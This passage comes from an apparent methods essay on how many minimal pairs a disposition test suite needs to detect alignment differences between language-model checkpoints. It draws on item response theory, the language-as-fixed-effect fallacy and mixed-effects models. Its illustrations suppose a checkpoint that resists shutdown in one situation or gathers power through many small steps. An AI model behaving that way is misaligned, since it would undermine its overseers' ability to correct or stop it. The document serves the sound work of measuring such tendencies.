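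The preliminary run also overestimated the change in self-interest. With the new questions Kaplan wrote for the main experiment, the fall was 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage was to be expected, since Kaplan had chosen self-interest for its large fall. The early interval, from about 7 to 30 points, includes the later estimate. A tester who explores many dispositions with a few pairs each should then measure the most promising ones again with new pairs.

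The figure of 30 questions does not carry over to base models. Likelihood scoring avoids most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons, so a minimal-pair suite might need fewer scenarios for the same precision. But a pair of fixed texts may be more sensitive to wording than a question the model answers in its own words. Only a pilot study on base models could show which effect is larger.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

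Some pairs reveal more about a model than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how much each item contributes. In its usual form for yes-or-no scores, the probability that a model favours the aligned text is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the strength of the model's disposition, and *a* and *b* describe the pair. The difficulty *b* is the value of *θ* at which the model is equally likely to favour either text. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the probability rises around that point.

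Suppose two pairs both have a discrimination (*a*) of 2, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other a difficulty of 3. If training raises a model's *θ* from 0 to 0.5, the probability of an aligned result (*P*) rises from 50 to 73 percent on the easier pair, but only from 0.2 to 0.7 percent on the harder one. A pair's information about *θ* is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), so at *θ* = 0 the easier pair provides about 100 times as much information as the harder one. Doubling the discrimination of a pair whose difficulty equals *θ* quadruples its information.

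To estimate *a* and *b*, a tester needs many models' scores on a large collection of items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Estimating a model's score on the full test is easier than detecting a small difference between two similar models.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of comparing checkpoints. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six ability tests from the results of 102 models, then followed six other models through pretraining, with 61 to 94 checkpoints for each. After each answer, their method re-estimates the checkpoint's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that level. Later checkpoints therefore receive harder questions than early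 ones.

To measure noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls between successive checkpoints and divided the total by the net change over the whole run. The result is about 1 for a score that rises steadily and much higher for a noisy one.

| Questions per test | Random questions, plain accuracy | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
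| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions gave a curve about as smooth as 500 random ones. Fifty adaptive questions predicted a model's rank on a related test slightly better than 500 random ones. The fixed set of 100 questions from *tinyBenchmarks* had a noise score of 30.5, which was worse than that of 100 random questions. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the reduction in noise comes from adapting the questions to each checkpoint.

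However, these results concern abilities, which improve greatly during pretraining. A disposition may hardly change between the first checkpoint and the last, and the same amount of noise would then hide the change. Adaptive testing also gives different models different questions, so a tester can no longer subtract one model's score on a pair from another's. To keep that comparison, the tester could choose one set of pairs that is informative for both checkpoints.

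Item selection reduces the number of pairs a model has to score, but someone still has to write the full collection and test many models on it. The reduction matters for chat models that write long answers. A base model only has to read two short texts per pair, so scoring the whole collection is usually practical, and the whole collection contains at least as much information as any subset of it. For disposition suites, item response theory may be more useful for deciding which pairs to write next and which to weight more heavily.

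The formula above also applies only to yes-or-no scores. *Data*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on AI measurement, notes that continuous scores carry more information but require extensions such as Beta-IRT. A tester who wants to use both margins and item selection would need such a model.

Tests of safety show similar but smaller gains. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks, aiming for a correlation above 0.90 with the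 ranking of models on the full test. Where adaptive selection could reach that target, it cut the number of questions by at least 80 percent. But a short test can rank very different models accurately even if it can't separate models with similar scores.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, extends the approach to questions that measure more than one trait. It used results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The analysis found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, without any information about which benchmark was supposed to measure which. The most informative 10 percent of questions, with a mix of difficulties, gave nearly the same estimates of the models' strengths on these dimensions as the full set, and keeping 50 percent often came closer still. However, the plain average worked slightly better for ranking models by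 their performance on random unseen questions.

The same analysis shows why separating models well is, by itself, a poor reason to keep a question. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Selecting the questions that best separate models on such a test would produce a shorter and more precise measure of reasoning. In a minimal-pair suite, some pairs might separate models well only because one of the two texts is harder to understand.

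### Differences that the selected pairs miss

Item selection favours pairs on which known models have disagreed, so it may discard the pairs that would reveal a new kind of difference. Suppose every earlier checkpoint accepts shutdown in the middle of a task. Pairs about that situation would appear uninformative, so a selection procedure would drop them. If a later checkpoint resisted shutdown only in that situation, the shortened suite would not detect it.

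Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that short safety tests can miss differences between existing models. They formed 8,911 pairings of 134 models and checked whether a 40-question test could separate the two models in each pairing on at least one benchmark. The test failed for only 41 pairings, but the models in those pairings gave different results on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. Some of these disagreements are noise, because a model does not always repeat its own answers. Still, 24 of the 41 pairings matched versions or size variants from the same developer, and checkpoints of one training run are likely to be at least as similar.

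The estimates can also fail for models unlike those used to make them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no known model answers correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot separate stronger models from one another. They recommend updating the estimates regularly. Ai2 used only models released by March 2025 and does not know how well its results apply to newer ones.

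The estimates can be unreliable even for known models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that methods suited to large benchmarks could produce wrong item estimates and model rankings when the set of models was small or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. A tester with a few dozen checkpoints from two or three training runs would have both problems.

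Selecting the best items also exaggerates their quality, much as Kaplan's preliminary run exaggerated the change in self-interest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating questions. On HarmBench, these questions kept only 38 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average raised this to 76 percent.

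Defenders of small suites can reply that the objection does not apply to margins or multiple wordings, since neither involves dropping pairs on which models agree. But any small suite covers few situations. If a change affects only 2 percent of the situations a suite is meant to represent, a random sample of 30 scenarios has a 55 percent chance of missing them all, however precisely the tester measures each scenario.

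A partial remedy is to keep a random sample of the discarded pairs and score it along with the selected ones. If a new checkpoint differs from its predecessors on 5 percent of the discarded pairs, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one pair where it differs. Every earlier model agreed on the discarded pairs, so even one clear reversal would be a reason to score the whole collection.

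## Are the pairs a sample, or are they the whole test?

Large suites average out the item variance, and small, precise suites are designed to reduce it. Both approaches treat the variance as error, which is right only if the pairs represent others that the tester did not write. If the 200 pairs in the running example are the only ones that matter, checkpoint B's lead over A is exactly 6 points, and a second run would give the same result. If they are a sample from a very large population of pairs, the lead has a standard error of 3.6 points and may be due to chance.

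In cases in between, the tester draws *n* pairs at random from a finite population of *N*, and the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − *n*/*N*). If the population had 400 pairs, the standard error in the example would be 2.5 points and B's lead would be significant. If it had 200, the standard error would be zero. The tester can't infer *N* from the scores, so they have to decide what the pairs represent.

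### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced the same problem with words. An experiment might show 24 people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and ask them to press a button as soon as they recognise each word. The researcher then averages each person's times for nouns and for verbs, and tests whether people are faster on verbs. This test treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, as if the language had no other nouns or verbs. If a few of the chosen verbs are unusually familiar, nearly everyone will recognise them quickly, and testing more people will only make the result look more reliable.

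E. B. Coleman raised the problem in 1964 in *Generalizing to a Language Population*, and Herbert H. Clark's 1973 article *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* made it widely known. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that the analysis has to account for both sources of variation. Clark also asked how many language researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had committed the fallacy. The answer was "almost everyone", as quoted in *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*, a volume of a Dutch language journal.

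Clark's remedy uses two *F* values. An *F* value compares the difference between two conditions with the variation expected from chance, so a larger value is stronger evidence. *F*1 comes from averaging over the words and treating people as the sample. *F*2 comes from averaging over the people and treating words as the sample. A single test that allows for both kinds of sampling has a lower bound that is easy to compute:

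min *F*′ = *F*1 × *F*2 / (*F*1 + *F*2)

Suppose the experiment gives an *F*1 of 9 and an *F*2 of 6. The thresholds for significance at the 5 percent level are about 4.3 and 4.1, so both results are significant. But min *F*′ is 54/15, or 3.6, which is below its threshold of 4.0, so the experiment has not shown that people in general recognise verbs in general faster.

The reciprocal of the formula, 1/min *F*′ = 1/*F*1 + 1/*F*2, shows why. Each fraction is the error relative to the size of the effect. The formula adds the error from the choice of people to the error from the choice of words, so min *F*′ is always smaller than either *F* value.

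Many researchers thought min *F*′ too strict. According to Barr and colleagues, the *Journal of Memory and Language* for a time expected authors to report it but never required it to be significant. The usual rule became that *F*1 and *F*2 should each be significant, which the invented experiment would satisfy. Simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), partly supported the complaint, because min *F*′ was very conservative when the words varied little or when people differed little in how they responded to the treatment. They also found that *F*1 or *F*2 alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false alarms as intended, which at a nominal 5 percent means a false alarm in at least half of all comparisons.

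### Two checkpoints are two subjects

In a comparison of language models, the models are like the people in a psychology experiment and the pairs are like the words. Comparing two fixed checkpoints is therefore like running an experiment with one person per condition. A psychologist who ignores the variation between words can still estimate some of the error from the differences between people, but a tester with two checkpoints can't do the same, because nearly all the replication comes from the pairs.

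The formula for min *F*′ also covers a claim about only the two model files, A and B. The choice of subjects then adds no error, so 1/*F*1 is zero and min *F*′ equals *F*2. In the running example, *F*2 is the square of 6/3.6, or about 2.8. This is below the threshold of 3.9, so the result is not significant, which agrees with the confidence interval. If the claim is about the method that produced B, the tester also needs *F*1 and cannot compute it from one model per condition.

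Clark also considered giving each person a different random set of words. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, explains that the ordinary test over people is then correct, because differences between words show up as differences between people. With only two checkpoints, this design would be a poor choice because the tester would lose the benefit of pairing.

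### When items are chosen or matched

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that researchers seldom draw their words at random, so a test that assumes random sampling cannot establish that a result holds for the language as a whole. They thought it was better to repeat the experiment with other materials. The objection also applies to disposition suites, because authors compose their pairs deliberately. This does not make the pairs the whole test, but choosing them by judgment does make a general claim riskier than the standard error suggests. The tester can either limit the claim to the pairs in the suite or collect evidence from other pairs.

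In another reply, *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) agreed that the habit of running two separate tests was unfounded. They had found it in 120 of 124 relevant articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* from 1993 to 1997. But they argued that in many experiments the ordinary test over people, *F*1, is correct by itself, because the researcher controls the variation between items, either by matching them (for example, pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency) or by counterbalancing, so that every item appears in every condition.

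The two texts in each minimal pair match except for the trait, and both checkpoints score every pair. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's removes whatever affects both alike, but the change from A to B still varies from pair to pair. In the running example, B moves toward the aligned text on 32 pairs and away from it on 20. Matching is a good reason to analyse the scores as paired differences, but the error still has to include the item variance.

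A follow-up article, *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), discusses counterbalanced experiments in which only some items show the effect. This is normal for a disposition suite with yes-or-no scores. In the running example, 148 of the 200 pairs show no difference between the checkpoints. The argument for *F*1 also depends on having a sample of people to estimate the error from, and two checkpoints do not provide one.

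Matching also has a drawback. Psychological Statistics points out that restricting the items in a design also restricts the population to which the results apply. If an author accepts only pairs in which changing one word reverses the trait, the suite covers only situations that fit this form. A model that gathers power gradually, through twenty reasonable-looking steps in a long plan, would be hard to describe in such a pair.

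### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions like them. For a disposition suite, the counterparts are the preference rate on the suite's own pairs and the preference rate on all pairs that would fit the same specification.

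NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares chat models on a set of science questions and notes that two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. The two estimates may be the same number, but they have different errors. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in a model's answers from one attempt to the next, while the error in generalized accuracy also comes from the choice of questions.

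Suppose A and B were chat models that each answered 200 questions once, with the same results as in the running example. Suppose also that randomness in the answers caused 60 percent of the variance in the paired difference. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the gap would be 2.8 points, and any gap above 5.4 points would be significant. For generalized accuracy, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the threshold 7 points. The 6-point gap would therefore be significant for these 200 questions but not for questions of this kind in general.

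The usual formula for the standard error includes both sources. NIST finds that it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also use mixed-effects models, which can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

Likelihood scoring has no randomness in the answers, so if the pairs are the whole test, the interval for the score has no width. Any two checkpoints with different scores then differ for certain on that suite, even if the gap comes from one pair in 200. The tester learns very little from this, because almost any further training changes some margins, and a few of them will cross zero.

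### What the tester wants to claim

Sometimes the pairs are the whole test. A developer might keep 40 shutdown scenarios on which every release must favour the aligned text, or might check whether compressing a model has changed its preference on any of 200 existing pairs. Such a test doesn't need a statistical power calculation, and its length depends on how many scenarios the developer considers critical.

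The average score is a poor summary for this purpose. B has a higher preference rate than A, but on 20 pairs A favours the aligned text and B favours the opposite one. If one of those pairs describes a critical scenario, B's gains on 32 others do not make up for it. A fixed list can also refute a universal claim because, as Psychological Statistics notes, a single item can be a counterexample. One clear pair is enough to disprove the claim that B favours accepting shutdown in every situation.

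Most claims about dispositions go beyond the pairs in the suite. Calling one model "more power-seeking" than another is a claim about how they respond to many situations, nearly all of which the suite leaves out. Even the 40 critical scenarios usually represent a wider set of situations, because a model in use will rarely receive those exact sentences.

Yarkoni (2020) argues in *The generalizability crisis* that a statistical test supports a verbal claim only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Psychologists routinely allow for variation between people, but few allow for variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them. Ignoring this variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Error bars that cover only variation between prompt formats, such as those of Tice and colleagues, are too narrow in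 the same way when someone uses them to support a claim about misalignment in general.

Yarkoni's argument also limits what a suite can show even when the tester treats its pairs as a sample. In the running example, the interval from −1 to +13 points accounts for how the result might vary with other pairs of the same sort, but not with a different format, such as a conversation instead of a short story, or a different definition of power-seeking.

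Testers who are unsure which view fits their suite can use Barr and colleagues' criterion: a factor is sampled if its members would change when someone ran the same experiment again. Suppose a reviewer rejects one pair as ambiguous, and the author replaces it with a pair about a different machine and operator. The pairs are a sample if the suite still measures the same disposition, and they are the whole test if the replacement changes what the suite tests, as it would on a list of required scenarios. By this criterion, most disposition suites are samples. A tester can still report both results for A and B, a lead of exactly 6 points on these pairs and an interval from −1 to +13 for pairs like them.

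### What the pairs could be a sample of

If the pairs are a sample, they must come from some population. For hand-written pairs, the most defensible choice is the set of pairs that the same author would write from the same brief. One author may set every scene in a laboratory, and another may make the resisting system sound like a film villain. The usual standard error accounts for chance variation in which pairs an author happened to write, but not for habits like these.

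More pairs from the same author cannot fix this. Suppose, for illustration, that the true gap between A and B varies across authors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the standard error of the gap when the tester wants to generalise to other authors.

| Pairs in total | One author | Ten authors, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |

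With one author, the standard error can never fall below 3 points. Ten authors who wrote 20 pairs each would give an error only slightly larger than that of one author who wrote 5,000.

Generated pairs come from a more clearly defined population than hand-written pairs. If a language model writes each pair separately from the same prompt and settings, the pairs are random draws from everything it could produce under those conditions, so the statistical assumptions hold better. But few people care about that population for its own sake. It consists of the scenarios that one generator is most likely to write, and any filtering afterwards changes it. Combining pairs from several generators widens the population, although models trained on similar text may produce similar scenarios.

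A tester can instead define the population first. For shutdown, this could be a grid of 10 settings, 6 reasons for the shutdown, 5 stages of the task and 4 levels of loss to the system, which makes 1,200 kinds of situation. Drawing 200 of these at random and writing one pair for each gives a random sample of the grid. Correcting for the finite population would lower the standard error from 3.6 to about 3.3 points. The reduction would be somewhat smaller in practice, because each situation could be worded in many ways. Choosing the grid still takes judgment, but other people can inspect it and argue about what it leaves out.

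The choice of population can change the answer. Tice and colleagues found a 6-point rise in misaligned choices on questions drawn from articles, but not on questions drawn from textbooks. If the questions were independent and 26 percent of them were discordant, as in the running example, a difference this large between the two sets would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two sets probably represent different populations, and reporting a single figure for the effect on misalignment would hide the difference between them.

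### A second suite from the same specification

The most direct way to find out whether a gap extends beyond one suite is to have someone else write a second suite from the same specification. The specification should define the trait, the range of situations, the format and the rules for accepting a pair. The second author works from it alone, without seeing the first suite or its scores. Both suites are then run on the same two checkpoints, so that any change in the gap comes from the pairs. Kaplan's second set of questions about self-interest was only a partial check of this kind. Kaplan wrote both sets, so the comparison could not show how much the result depended on the author.

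Two suites of 200 pairs provide a weak check on whether the authors' habits affect the gap between A and B. Even if those habits have no effect, the difference between the two suites' gaps has a standard error of 5.1 points. If B leads by 6 points on the first suite, any gap from −4 to +16 on the second would be unsurprising. A 3-point lead for B on the second suite would bring its lead across both to 4.5 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 9.5.

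The tester should compare the sizes of the two gaps. Checking whether each suite gives a significant result would be misleading, because if the true gap is 6 points, each suite has a 39 percent chance of reaching significance, and both will do so only about 15 percent of the time.

Larger suites make the comparison informative. With 2,000 pairs in each and the same item variance, chance would rarely make the two gaps differ by more than about 3 points. If both suites put B about 6 points ahead, the result does not depend on one author's way of writing pairs. If one suite shows a 6-point gap and the other shows none, the specification was loose enough for the two authors to measure different things. The tester should then report both gaps and find out which kinds of situation produce the difference before paying for more pairs.

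## How much does the difference between models vary from pair to pair?

For any population of pairs, the number a tester needs depends on the item variance (the variance of the paired difference). Pairs can differ greatly from one another without increasing this variance. The table gives invented margins for two suites of four pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
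| First suite, checkpoint A | −3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| First suite, checkpoint B | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second suite, checkpoint A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second suite, checkpoint B | 1.9 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

In the first suite, the margins vary widely because some of the aligned texts are more natural sentences than others under both checkpoints. But B's margin is 0.5 higher than A's on every pair, so the item variance is zero and a single pair would be enough to measure the gap. In the second suite, A's margins are almost the same across pairs, but B's margin is higher than A's on two pairs, lower on one and equal on the last. The item variance is 1.5, and a tester would need about 47 such pairs to detect a gap of 0.5 with 80 percent power.

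Pairing cancels only the first kind of variation. A tester who looks at one checkpoint's scores alone sees mostly that kind and could easily conclude that the second suite is more precise.

### The mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates both kinds of variation. It has fixed effects, which are the same for every pair, and random effects, which differ from pair to pair and which the analyst treats as draws from a bell curve. For yes-or-no scores it is

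logit *P*(aligned) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × model + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ × model

Here *P* is the probability that a checkpoint favours the aligned text of pair *i*. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is 0 when *P* is 50 percent. The variable "model" is 0 for checkpoint A and 1 for checkpoint B. The four terms are:

- *b*₀, the log-odds for A on an average pair.
- *b*₁, the change in log-odds from A to B on an average pair. This is the difference the tester wants to detect.
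- *u*ᵢ, the random intercept, which is higher for pairs that make the aligned text easy to favour for both checkpoints.
- *v*ᵢ, the random slope, which is the amount by which the change on pair *i* departs from the average change.

Suppose *b*₀ is 0.5 and *b*₁ is 0.4. The table shows three pairs.

| *u*ᵢ | *v*ᵢ | *P* for A | *P* for B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 88% | 92% | +4 points |
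| −0.5 | 0 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | 50% | 38% | −12 points |

The first two pairs have the same slope but change by different amounts in percentage points, because the same change in logits produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0 and 100 percent. Some of the variation between pairs therefore depends on the scale. A tester who reports preference rates has to include this variation, even though it comes from the intercepts in the logit model.

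Likelihood scoring is not random, so the probability *P* makes sense only if each pair represents several possible wordings of one scenario. *P* is then the share of those wordings for which the checkpoint assigns the higher likelihood to the aligned text.

Software can also code the two checkpoints differently. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016) use +1 and −1 in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of psychology designs in which both people and stimuli are samples. With this coding, the slope is half the difference between conditions, so its variance has to be multiplied by four before it is used in a sample-size formula for the difference.

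### What one score per pair can show

The same model works for margins if the analyst drops the logit and adds an error term *e* for each score:

margin = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × model + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ × model + *e*

Subtracting A's margin from B's on the same pair leaves *b*₁ + *v*ᵢ + (*e* for B − *e* for A). The intercept cancels, which is the benefit of pairing. The slope and the errors remain, and we can't separate them with only one difference per pair.

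The ordinary paired *t*-test does not require separating real variation between pairs from noise. It divides the average difference by its standard error, which is calculated from the standard deviation of the paired differences, and that standard deviation already includes both. For the same reason, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) concludes that an analysis with a single observation per cell does not need random slopes, the terms that let the difference between models vary from pair to pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that with two models and shared questions, the *F* value from a linear model with question effects is exactly the square of the paired *t* value. In the running example, *t* is 1.67 and *F* is 2.8, so a tester with one score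 per pair gains nothing by fitting the more elaborate model.

Yes-or-no scores do not provide enough information to estimate the variance of the slopes. In the running example, the four cells (100, 20, 32 and 48 pairs) must add up to 200, so they supply only three independent numbers, and estimating *b*₀, *b*₁ and the variance of the intercepts uses all three. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses the scores of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, omits the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language because each combination has only one score, which makes the interaction impossible to separate from noise.

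A tester needs repeated observations of each scenario to estimate the slope variance separately. These can come from paraphrases or from different framings, such as a news report and a diary entry about the same shutdown. A tester can also score each pair on several checkpoints of one training run. The number of training steps then replaces "model" as the predictor, and each pair gets its own rate of change. Under Barr's guideline, an analysis that tests a trend over time and has repeated observations should include a random slope for time.

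A mixed-effects model that compares more than two language models at once can lose nearly all the benefit of pairing if it has no intercept for each question. Mandujano Reyes compared six open language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, an ability test with 14 subjects. The first mixed-effects model had a random intercept for each subject but none for each question, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding the question intercepts lowered it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 of the paired test.

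The corrected model still uses one standard error for all 15 comparisons among the six language models. If a tester fitted it to twenty checkpoints, it would average the item variance over comparisons between near and distant checkpoints. The standard error would probably be too large for comparing neighbouring checkpoints and too small for comparing the first with the last. Computing the paired differences separately for each comparison avoids this.

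### When more wordings stop helping

For *n* scenarios with *K* wordings each, the earlier formula for the variance of the average difference between two checkpoints becomes

slope variance / *n* + wording variance / (*n* × *K*)

The slope variance is the scenario variance of that formula, and extra wordings do not reduce it.

Suppose the item variance of 1.5 in the second suite above consists of 0.5 slope variance and 1.0 wording variance. A tester has 30 scenarios and wants to detect a difference of 0.3 in the average margin.

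| Wordings per scenario | Pairs in total | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.22 | 27% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 6 | 180 | 0.15 | 52% |
| 20 | 600 | 0.14 | 60% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.13 | 64% |

Adding more wordings cannot raise the power of this suite above 64 percent. Reaching 80 percent takes at least 44 scenarios, even with unlimited wordings of each. With one wording each, 131 scenarios would be enough, so 131 separate pairs give more power here than 600 pairs built on 30 scenarios.

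Judd and colleagues describe the same ceiling in psychology, where researchers often expect that enough participants will give adequate power. In one of their examples, participants respond to stimuli in two conditions, each stimulus appears in only one condition, and the true effect is half a standard deviation. By their formula, 8 stimuli that account for 30 percent of the variance limit power to about 20 percent, however many people take part. With 32 stimuli that account for 10 percent of the variance, the limit is about 99 percent. Other things being equal, a minimal-pair suite has a higher ceiling than this design because both checkpoints score every pair, so only variance in the slopes lowers the ceiling.

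They also point out that when one sample is nested in another, as wordings are in scenarios, enlarging the higher-level sample is usually worthwhile. The formula supports this for a fixed total number of pairs, because the wording term stays the same however the tester divides the total, and the slope term is smallest with one wording per scenario.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is, and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than adding items. One of their main measures is the absolute distance between a model's average response and the average human rating. When an item has few ratings, noise inflates this distance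 for both models and obscures the difference between them. Noise in individual wordings makes an average margin less precise but does not shrink the expected gap, so the finding is not a reason to write a hundred versions of each pair.

The formula assumes that each scenario has its own wordings. If all the pairs share the same few formats, a third term appears:

format variance / *K*

Here *K* is the number of shared formats, and the format variance is how much the gap between the two checkpoints, averaged over all scenarios, changes from one format to another. As with the variation between authors, adding pairs does not reduce this term. If the gap in the running example varied across formats with a standard deviation of 2 points and every pair used the same format, the standard error would be at least 2 points even with 100,000 pairs. Varying the format from scenario to scenario takes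 little effort and makes this error shrink as the suite grows.

### The dispute over random slopes

Once a suite has several wordings per scenario, the analyst has to choose which random effects to include. Barr and colleagues argue that a test of a hypothesis chosen in advance should include every random slope the design allows. Without them, the analysis treats six wordings of a scenario that happens to favour B as six separate pieces of evidence for B.

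Barr's simulations show how serious the error can be. They used 24 units, such as scenarios, split into two groups, and measured each unit in two conditions. The test checked whether the effect of the condition differed between the groups. In a disposition suite, this would be like testing whether the gap between two checkpoints is larger on shutdown pairs than on deception pairs. The simulated data had no such difference, so a correct test should have reported one 5 percent of the time.

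| Observations per unit and condition | False alarms with intercepts only | False alarms with random slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 16 | 40% | 6.3% |

With intercepts only, more repetition made the result worse, because the analysis counted each additional observation as new evidence about the same 24 units.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that unnecessary slopes reduce power. They simulated an experiment with 50 people and 20 items in which the treatment effect was the same for all people and items. The analysis with all random slopes detected a real effect 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the analysis with only random intercepts. They recommend starting with the full set of slopes and removing those the data do not support. In their simulations, this gave more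 power than the full model when the slopes varied little, without many more false alarms. The advantage was larger in a smaller experiment with 30 people and 10 items.

The full model loses much of its power because its test is too conservative. When there was no effect, it gave false alarms only 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for the intercept-only model. Relaxing the full model's threshold until the two rates matched would raise its power to roughly 45 percent, nearly the same as the intercept-only model's. Barr and colleagues had run a similar simulation and considered the loss of power negligible.

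For disposition suites, Barr and colleagues have the better argument. Two checkpoints that differ in training will hardly ever differ by the same amount on every scenario, so a slope variance of exactly zero is implausible. Including slopes also sacrifices less power as the number of scenarios grows, and Matuschek and colleagues themselves allow that much larger experiments could be different. A tester can avoid the dispute by averaging the margins over the wordings of each scenario and running a paired *t*-test on the averages. If every scenario has the same number of wordings, this gives the test that the slopes are meant to provide.

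Some studies of language models still leave out the slopes. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tests whether models carry a preference for hierarchical grammar from one language to another. Its analysis of 72 training runs includes random intercepts for items and runs, but it assumes that each training condition shifts all items equally on the logit scale. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which compares moral judgments by groups of models and by single models, is closer to a test of dispositions. It considered three sets of random effects. One let the effect of repetition vary between dilemmas, but none let the effect of the group vary, although that was the effect under study. If group discussion changes judgments much more on some dilemmas than on others, the error bars are too narrow for a claim about dilemmas in general.

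*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines results on how well language models grade short answers. It reports that analyses with only random intercepts could be too optimistic, because a model may grade some questions reliably and others badly.

### Evidence from tests of language models

Most available estimates come from ability tests. NIST fitted its mixed-effects models to the results of 22 language models on three such tests, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages.

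The mixed-effects models also separate the variance in scores between questions from the variance within them. For example, the tested language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, answering questions about small tables of data and judging whether arguments are valid. Scores varied more between questions on the table task, so adding questions would help most there. Answers to the same question varied more on the argument task, where repeated answers would help most. Likelihood scoring does not have this variation within questions.

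NIST also found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. People who write disposition pairs may be no better at predicting which of their pairs will separate two checkpoints.

Prompts are a further source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much of an evaluation's error comes from items, prompts, sampling settings and the language models used as judges. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large.

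Applying that correction to minimal pairs would be a mistake. In the safety application, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular items for another 17 percent, and the wording of the prompt for less than half a percent. A minimal-pair suite has no judge, so it avoids most of this error.

Messing's analysis of MMLU is more relevant. It also needs no judge, and it covers three language models, 200 questions and four wordings of the prompt. Differences in difficulty between questions within a subject made up 72 percent of the variance of the average score. Variation in how the three models responded to particular questions made up 10.5 percent, and all prompt effects combined made up 2.7 percent.

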